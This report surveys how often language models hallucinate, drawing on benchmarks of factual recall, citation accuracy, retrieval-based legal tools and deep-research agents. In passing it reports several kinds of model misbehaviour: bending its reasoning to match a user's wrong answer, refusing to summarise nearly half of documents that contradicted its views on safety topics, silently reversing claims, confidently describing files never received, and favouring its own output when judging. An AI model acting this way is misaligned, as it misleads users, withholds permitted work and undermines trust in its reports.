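These models abstained needlessly about as often as they answered unanswerable questions, so they had no general bias towards guessing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) found a very different result for programming, using 17 open models and requests that no program could satisfy. The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of these requests and refused 31%, but wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests. Larger models were better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but hardly better at noticing that a plausibly named software package did not exist.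 A model with 671 billion parameters wrote code for every invented JavaScript and Rust package in the test. Rewording the requests changed the rate of ungrounded code by 21 percentage points, so the models' caution depends partly on phrasing.

### How an early mistake shapes the rest

A model can't delete a token once it has produced it. Suppose a user asks whether 7,387 is a prime number and wants the verdict first. The model has to produce "Yes" or "No" before it has written out any division. If it picks "Yes", the text now contains a claim that the number is prime, and in the training text such claims usually come with supporting reasons. The most likely continuation is a list of small numbers that don't divide 7,387. The model is much less likely to write that 83 × 89 = 7,387. Kalai and colleagues list this effect, known as snowballing, among the causes of hallucination that other researchers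 have identified.

One mistake can also lead to several more. If a model places a dissertation at the wrong university, it will tend to name a supervisor and department that fit that university. The details agree with one another, so the passage looks more reliable than a single wrong name would.

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model fitted its reasoning to an answer the user had supplied. It had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by five, and the prompt included the user's own result, 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that makes the final answer 4. (The real value, in radians, is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the user's result, the model's working changed to match. Models' tendency to agree with users is a wider problem, but an early error in a model's own text can constrain the rest of its answer in much the same way.

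In another example, a trick question led the same model to start giving dangerous instructions before it had identified what the request was about. It usually refused at the start of its second sentence. Grammar and consistency with the earlier words kept it from stopping within the first sentence, and it continued for longer when told to avoid punctuation. This was a safety refusal and not a factual correction, but a model may also be better able to retract a claim in a new sentence than in the middle of one.

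Snowballing, in which an early error makes a poor choice harder to reverse, can't explain the first mistake. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the choice between answering and abstaining was nearly always visible before the model produced its first token.

### Known facts and habitual answers

In the earlier test with pairs of similar scientists, Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each candidate. With little thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors. For every model and setting, at most 5.5% of errors came from items where the model got both separate questions wrong.

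When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and thinking setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the two people when given the facts, but they failed when they had to recall the right fact and apply it in the same step.

Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, so the errors don't come from simply choosing the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suspect more specific associations, such as a strong link between a person and a certain award or university. They can't confirm this because they had no access to the models' training text or internal states.

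Errors of this kind are also hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that build on familiar associations with the subject from those that don't. Models fine-tuned to decline questions that had produced the other kind declined only 28% of questions that had produced association-based hallucinations. Training directly on association-based hallucinations raised this to just 33%. The paper attributes this to a model's internal state mainly reflecting whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which it may be doing even when its answer is wrong. A familiarity signal would then fail where fluent, specific errors are most convincing.

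### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities, but rewarding only correct answers pushes a model towards overconfidence. Take a set of questions like the Ebola example, where the model gives its four candidate years probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and each is right that often. If the software samples from these probabilities, the answer will be right 34% of the time (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If the model always gives its first choice, it will be right 50% of the time. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes the probability of the first choice towards 1. The model becomes more accurate, but its probabilities now imply near-certainty about answers that are wrong half the time.

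This fits the 2023 chart in which GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't show how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are. The size of the effect also depends on the reward. Under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, a model does best by giving its first choice when that answer's chance of being right is above *t* and abstaining otherwise. Training methods that reward abstention apply this idea.

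Post-training can also make a model more cautious while its probabilities become less reliable. In the pickleball example, it led the model to admit that it did not know, and Gemma 2's developers reported that training examples with refusals improved factuality. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But more than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were still wrong, so a user could not assume it knew the answer just because it gave one.

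### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that writes out intermediate steps can do the division needed to check whether 7,387 is prime before it answers. It can also recall more of what it has stored, as the earlier tests on Wikipedia facts showed. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on their scientist questions by running each model with less and more thinking. For DeepSeek, they compared its chat and reasoning modes. Newer models have since replaced all four.

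| Model | Errors with less thinking | Errors with more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Gemini's low error rates should be read with caution because it was used to help write the questions. More thinking helped most where the model already had the facts. On items where Claude answered both separate questions correctly, its error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.6%. On the rest, it fell only from 39.7% to 28.9%. For GPT and Gemini, more thinking came with a higher error rate on items with at least one missing fact, though Gemini had fewer than 100 such items in each setting.

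These questions forced a choice between two names, so they can't show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which extended reasoning did not reliably improve abstention. In *Refusing the Impossible*, stronger models expressed doubts about a request and then wrote the code anyway, and some reasoning models deliberated without reaching an answer. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before they answer, yet one abstained on 1% of the questions and the other on 52%. A difference that large probably comes from what their developers rewarded in post-training.

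## How often current models are wrong

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the earlier SimpleQA results (22 right, 26 wrong and 52 abstentions per 100 questions) give three error rates, depending on the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

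A model's wrong answers can be counted as a share of three different totals. The share of all questions shows how many false statements to expect, while the share of questions answered is the one to use when deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right measure its tendency to guess when it lacks the right answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes this last figure as the "hallucination rate", and readers can easily mistake it for one of the other two.

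### Facts from memory

The company's test, AA-Omniscience, asks questions with short, exact answers that only an expert is likely to know. One asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case. The models have no search engine or documents, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) described in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, also on 42 topics.

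Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8, an answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it does not know but names two possible candidates, the grader counts the question as not attempted. This agrees with the view of Kim and colleagues that an openly uncertain guess is not a hallucination. The two main measures are

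hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted),

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The table applies them to two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 79% |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 50% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 55% × 4% = 2.2% | 21% × 50% = 10.5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 52.8% | 10.5% |
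| Net score | 42.8 | 68.5 |

Model B makes about five times as many errors as Model A, although its hallucination rate is more than twelve times as high. It also answers 34 more questions correctly out of every 100. The choice between them depends on how much harm an error does. The net score subtracts one point per error, the penalty Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence threshold of 0.5. Model A would score higher if the penalty were more than about 4.1 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8. That might be a sensible penalty for a figure in a ministerial briefing, where a missing number does less harm than a wrong one.

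The real results show a similar contrast. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest thinking setting leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of all questions it answered incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% each. Neither has one of the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so each can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly and must have answered between 1% and 4% of all questions incorrectly. None of OpenAI's GPT-6 models ranks in the top three on accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

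LFM3-1.7B has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. It is tiny by current standards and can't have stored many specialist facts, so it presumably abstains often. A program that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025.

The best model at that time, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. It was therefore wrong on about 31% of all questions, with a hallucination rate of about 49%. Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor but makes fewer than half as many errors, because it answers far more questions correctly. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so these figures probably understate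 the improvement.

### Invented citations

When models improve this quickly, published error rates go out of date. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) measured how quickly this happens. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to effect size by release date and compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

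| Verdict | Share of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth or less of the effect remains) | 44% | Miscounting letters; fabricating citations; abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 34% | Inventing names of software packages; hallucinating in niche subjects; failing to recall a fact in reverse |
| Persists | 16% | Mostly findings about models' preferences and judgments |
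| Strengthened | 6% | Favouring their own output when acting as judges; matching praise to the user's preferences |

Most of the findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. An expired finding can still hold for some models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20 models.

In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write brief reviews of research. They looked up each citation and found that 55% were fake. Queen and Zou later sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, although some other models still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about Queen and Zou's study, Turner (2026) describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

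The 55% figure therefore describes a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, not AI today. Newer publications can have the same problem. Turner's example is an April 2026 PLOS One article, which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, warns in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

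### Real citations that do not support the claim

Walters and Wilder tested whether the cited works exist. A model can pass that test by citing real papers and still misreport what they contain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks for both kinds of error. The benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI legal research tools. After each of the model's first two answers, a second model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

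A judging program then splits the answers into individual claims, looks up the cited works and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the cited work does not support the claim. One model, for example, cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper says the test's answers should not change over time. For programming, the program judges each answer as a whole and marks it as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

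The table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, for the strongest models in the study. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
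| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

Search lowered the average rate a good deal, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal questions, and so did Opus 4.5 on programming questions. Search reduced wrong citations by a larger proportion than unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong citation fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the cited work did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, wrong citations fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

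Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Claude's rate may therefore be lower partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, and encyclopedia entries don't always meet a policy analyst's needs.

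Between 3% and 20% of the wrong citations in the first answer also reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates on legal questions rose with each turn, much like the snowballing described earlier. The rate on programming questions fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. More thinking had mixed effects. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that thought for longer also made more claims, so a lower rate did not always mean fewer errors.

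In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real ones. The researchers' explanation is that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right. Models may therefore be more likely to hallucinate about a real but little-known government evaluation than about an invented one.

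Differences between the two tests may explain why HalluHard's rates of 28.1% and 38.6% for wrong citations without search seem to contradict Queen and Zou's result. HalluHard counts a citation as wrong if its details are wrong, even when the work exists. Half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and its models are about a year older than the best ones Queen and Zou tested. Since Queen and Zou class hallucination in niche subjects as weakened but not expired, the leading models of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors on HalluHard, but still have an error rate well above zero.

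### The same question, asked again

A single score also doesn't show whether a model gets the same things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form 136 groups of four similar versions. Each model attempted every prompt six times, and the researchers calculated how often it would get all four versions in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

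| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Fable 5.2 is 4.4 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but nearly 19 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right. Small error rates also compound over a long document. If each of 40 figures in a briefing independently had a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 were right would be about 45%.

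The errors in this test were not independent, though. If they had been, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. Its errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always gets wrong. Giving it four tries and counting any correct answer raises its score by only 0.1 points, to 97.9%, so asking it the same question again would rarely expose a mistake. GPT-6 Luna is less consistent, and four tries raise its score from 74.8% to 85.4%. Small changes to the task matter more for the strong models. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group of four versions of a task, it usually failed on only one version and got the other three right on all six tries.

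These results have limited bearing on factual claims, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only groups, the nine best models got all 16 answers right between 83% and 97% of the time. Image errors are still relevant, because a miscount contradicts the picture and so is unfaithful to its source, and policy analysts do ask models to read charts. Another 8% of wrong answers came from models that solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, as with the car wash. People make mistakes on these prompts too. A single person got 90.8% of the original prompts right, even after the researchers had dropped those that more than one person in four got wrong.

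### Why the figures differ so much

A model's measured error rate probably depends most on the choice of questions. According to Fan and colleagues, models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics, even without web search. On HalluHard, also without search, GPT-5 had a rate of 71.8%. Most people's questions fall between these extremes. AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam also use questions chosen for difficulty, which earlier models had failed. These tests are useful for ranking models, but their error rates are not estimates for everyday use.

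Access to search changes what a test measures. AA-Omniscience tests memory alone, whereas many people use chatbots that can search. GPT-5 with thinking and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 22% right from memory. Commercial legal research tools still make errors even though they draw on a database of case law.

Model names can also mislead, because developers sell large and small models under the same brand. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra are both recent OpenAI models, but Luna was wrong on one in four single attempts and Astra on about one in 45. On HalluHard, the smallest GPT-5 model had a hallucination rate of 85.1%, compared with 71.8% for the standard model. An official whose department pays for a small, fast model can't rely on the largest model's score.

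Other models do most of the grading, and they also make mistakes. For HalluHard, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judging program's results matched theirs 97.0% of the time on whether the citation was right, but only 87.9% of the time on whether the cited work supported the claim. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgments. If every disagreement with the program were a false alarm, the true rate of unsupported content could be about 12 points lower than the measured 29.5%. Short answers are easier to grade. When Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the answers marked wrong in their test, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. Queen and Zou found that models increasingly favour their own output, which is another reason for caution when the grader and the tested model come from the same developer.

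The tests also score abstentions differently. AA-Omniscience gives no penalty for abstaining, whereas Humanity's First Exam counts a refusal as a failure, which lowered Fable 5.2's score for 16 correct answers by 2.5 points. HalluHard counts only the claims a model makes, so a model that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower figures but the same order. The exam still marks these hedged answers as wrong, although some of them would not be hallucinations under Kim and colleagues' definition.

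The share of documents containing a hallucination is usually higher than the share of claims that are hallucinated, because a document contains many claims. If 30% of claims are hallucinated and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one. HalluHard reports a rate per claim for law, research and medicine but a rate per answer for programming, so its average mixes the two. A legal benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* applies a stricter rule to whole documents, giving no credit to any that contain even one material hallucination, such as an invented judgment.

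## Giving the model documents to answer from

A model that can't recall a vacancy rate can still get it right if the figure is in the prompt. Retrieval software therefore searches a set of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. The model then answers from those passages, usually with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call this an "open-book" setting. Retrieval reduces errors but leaves many. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but the rate was still 30%.

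### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose an analyst wants last year's vacancy rate for rented flats in one region, which is in a table on page 40 of a housing survey. Before anyone can search the survey, the software has to extract its text, split it into passages and store them in an index. If the survey is a scanned image without a text layer, there may be nothing to index. If the split separates the table from a note saying it covers only furnished flats, the passage will be accurate but misleading. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked extracts that two AI research systems had copied from web pages and found that 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's had lost necessary context.

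The system then searches the documents for relevant passages. One common method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It can miss a survey that uses the term "unoccupied dwellings" if the question uses different words. Another method converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, so it may return the table for a neighbouring region.

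Neither method is always better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested each method with four language models, all now old, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

| Model | GDPR, shared words | GDPR, embeddings | Civil code, shared words | Civil code, embeddings |
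|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

On the civil code, switching to embeddings more than doubled GPT-5's rate but cut Mixtral's by two thirds. A department that buys such a system therefore has to test the model and retrieval method together on its own documents.

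AI search tools also miss articles they can't open. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. An earlier manual review had found 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. When two of the tools searched again with a university library login, their totals rose from 42 to 82 and from 15 to 79. Some older articles were available only as scanned images. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in a database that covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, compared with 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts. An evidence summary drawn from the open web may therefore leave out much of the research because it is behind a paywall.

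The software then ranks the results and keeps the best few. Similar wording is a poor guide to authority, though. Last year's housing survey probably reads much like one from five years ago, so the two may get nearly the same score. When Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked the legal tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case by another judge. They suspect that the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff, William Luther. A search can also return a false page, as with the planted articles on bixonimania.

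A model may not follow the right passage even when the prompt contains it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models generally accept, and the other contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the agreeing versions faithfully 99% of the time but the conflicting ones only 67%. Many of its failures were open refusals, and it declined to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents on safety-related subjects. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, instead reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of such cases.

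The experiment gives some reason to worry that a model would treat a surprising new evaluation in the same way. But most of the conflicting claims it used were false or harmful by design, so it doesn't show how often models override surprising findings that are true.

The last step is the citation, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined one small model and found that whether it cited depended heavily on names in the document matching names in the question. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports a test in which researchers pasted four words into a passage otherwise unrelated to the claim. Afterward, 9% to 15% of the cited sentences pointed to that passage on three datasets, and 3% did on a fourth.

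### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Law was an early market for retrieval, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested the company's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they could not later pick those that made the tools fail, and graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

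| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because so many of its responses were incomplete. Hallucinations made up about 46% of its complete responses, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

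These results are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and far stronger language models have appeared since. The newer results from Das and colleagues come from systems built for research, so they don't show how today's commercial tools perform. But lawyers still have to check what these tools produce. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 federal court case in which the writer of several filings admitted relying on legal statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

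### A real judgment cited for a law it struck down

One of the Stanford examples could easily have ended up in a policy briefing on homelessness. Lexis+ AI wrote that a new Missouri law, signed by the governor, made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour. It cited *Byrd v. State*, which an adviser could check.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Yes, the Missouri Supreme Court decided it in 2023 |
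| Does the link lead to a real judgment? | Yes |
| Does the judgment describe the camping ban? | Yes |
| Does it support the claim that the ban is in force? | No, the court struck the law down |

An adviser who searched the judgment for "camping" would find the ban and might stop there. The briefing would then cite the judgment that ended the law as evidence that the law still applied. The software may have split the judgment so that the model saw the description of the law without the ruling, but LexisNexis publishes too little about its system to confirm this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether the cited authority supports the claim for the relevant place and date, because a citation can be real without doing so.

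### Why real sources replace invented ones

Without retrieval, a model generates a citation's title, authors and year from memory, and may produce a plausible source that doesn't exist. Retrieval supplies these details, so the model only has to copy them. But the model still writes the claim itself, and nothing guarantees that the claim matches the retrieved passage. Retrieval therefore reduces invented sources more than misrepresented ones. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this change in legal AI, where systems that once fabricated citations now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete.

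Research agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, show the same pattern. In tests reported in *BizSage* (2026), the InternAgent-1.5 system invented only five citations, but about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Checking only whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed numbers. A similar error in a housing brief would be a real vacancy rate taken from the wrong year.

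Models still sometimes invent sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses cited by ten older systems. Between 3% and 13% did not open and had no record in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so they had probably never existed.

A real source can be misrepresented in more varied ways. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) sorts the errors into nine types. The table applies all but the ninth, "other", to an invented source: "In a trial with 400 tenants in Leeds, a rent subsidy cut evictions by 12%."

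| Type of error | Wrong citation of the trial |
|---|---|
| Numeric error | The subsidy cut evictions by 21% |
| Opposite | The subsidy had no effect on evictions |
| Entity error | The trial took place in Leicester |
| Tortured phrase | A "lease endowment" cut evictions |
| Over-generalisation | Rent subsidies cut evictions |
| Over-specific | The subsidy cut evictions among tenants under 25 |
| Partial evidence | The subsidy cut evictions and improved school attendance |
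| No evidence | Subsidies encourage landlords to build |

Over-generalisation is probably the most tempting of these for a policy writer, because the sentence reads better without Leeds and the 400 tenants.

The accompanying dataset, VeriCite, has 1,453 citations, of which 949 are wrong. The largest group of errors is "no evidence", with 431 citations. These counts don't show how common each error is in practice, because annotators created the wrong citations by altering correct ones. The researchers did find real published examples of all eight types in the table. One paper cited a study as recommending three focus groups, although that study had only counted how many groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96. The researchers who ran that study checked 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had mistaken its description for advice.

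People misreported sources long before chatbots. A 2015 review of medical journals, which VeriCite cites, estimated that 25.4% of citations misreported their source to some degree, and 11.9% seriously. A model can therefore repeat a misreading already in the literature. Automatic citation checkers can catch some of these errors, but only if they compare the claim with the source's text.

### Deep-research systems

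A deep-research system repeats the retrieval steps many times to write a long report. Typically, one model plans the work, others search and take notes, and a coordinating model combines the notes. The coordinating model may never see the original pages, so it can't correct an error in the notes.

Hirsch and colleagues checked the output of each step in three open systems against the material that step had received. One system, MS-Agent, made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences when it summarised one page at a time. Another, AI-Q, summarised all the results of a search together and made mistakes in 62.0%. These mistakes include missing citations as well as false statements. The systems also use different models, so the number of pages can't be the only reason for the gap. In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors arose when the coordinating model combined the notes. About 31% of that model's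 errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues put 130 research questions to 14 models with web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

| Maximum number of tool uses | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
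|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think that the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Longer searches may also produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The scoring was strict, since it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the downward trend is more informative than the exact percentages. Newer models have replaced both of the models tested.

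In the Spanish plume study, Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three newer tools all 102 articles, so the tools didn't have to search for sources, and asked for a synthesis. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written each synthesis found them largely accurate but not very insightful. All the works cited were real. NotebookLM used two direct quotations. It attributed one, a referee's comment, to the article under review, and gave the wrong page for the other. One synthesis repeated an error from several of the articles by describing the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition says it is dry.

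The tools also overstated agreement. One claimed "absolute consensus" despite instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. A related bias appears when models write citations from memory. In *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models filled in sentences that researchers had removed from published papers. Where the original sentence had contrasted or disagreed with earlier work, 12.5% to 31.1% of the replacements were supportive. The opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. A minister who asks whether experts agree may therefore get an answer that overstates their agreement.

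### Files the model never received

Retrieval can also fail before the model sees any text. An upload may fail without a warning, a scanned PDF may have no readable text, or a link may lead to a login page. The software may also cut off a long report. The model can still write a plausible summary from the file name, the request and its general knowledge of such documents.

Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (2026), an essay written by Claude, cites a test in which OpenAI removed images from prompts but still asked models about them. By its account, OpenAI's o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Both models are old, and the test used images, so the figures don't show how often current models invent summaries of missing reports. The essay recommends that software report what it read. Until software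 does this, a user can ask for an exact sentence from a page near the end and compare it with the file.

### Where retrieval helps and what a citation is worth

Retrieval helps most when one accessible document states the answer outright, as with a recent appointment, the wording of a clause or a figure in a single PDF. In these cases, it supplies what the model never learned or can't recall. Current tools also copy exact text well. In a separate task in the Spanish plume study, all 201 quotations that Codex and Claude Code supplied from the articles were word for word.

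Giving the model documents helps least when the answer depends on weighing many of them, when a later decision has changed the rule, or when no document has the answer. The evidence on questions with a false premise is mixed. The tools in the Stanford study were most accurate on these, but Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on the ones they wrote by hand. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because the Stanford study counted as correct a reply that no relevant sources existed. Das and colleagues also found that questions written for legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written for civil officers or citizens, so an official may get worse results than a lawyer from the same system.

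A citation makes an answer look as if someone has checked it. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may give readers a false sense of trust, though they did not test readers. In their figures for GPT-5.4, the cited page supported 47.7% of the model's claims. Practically all of the links worked, so a reader who sees one open learns almost nothing about whether the claim is right. The page was on the right topic in 93.7% of cases. Even if every supported claim cited an on-topic page, knowing that a page is on topic would raise the chance that it supports the claim only from 47.7% to 50.9%. To learn more, the reader has to find the passage and compare it with the claim.

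## Detecting doubt, abstaining and checking answers

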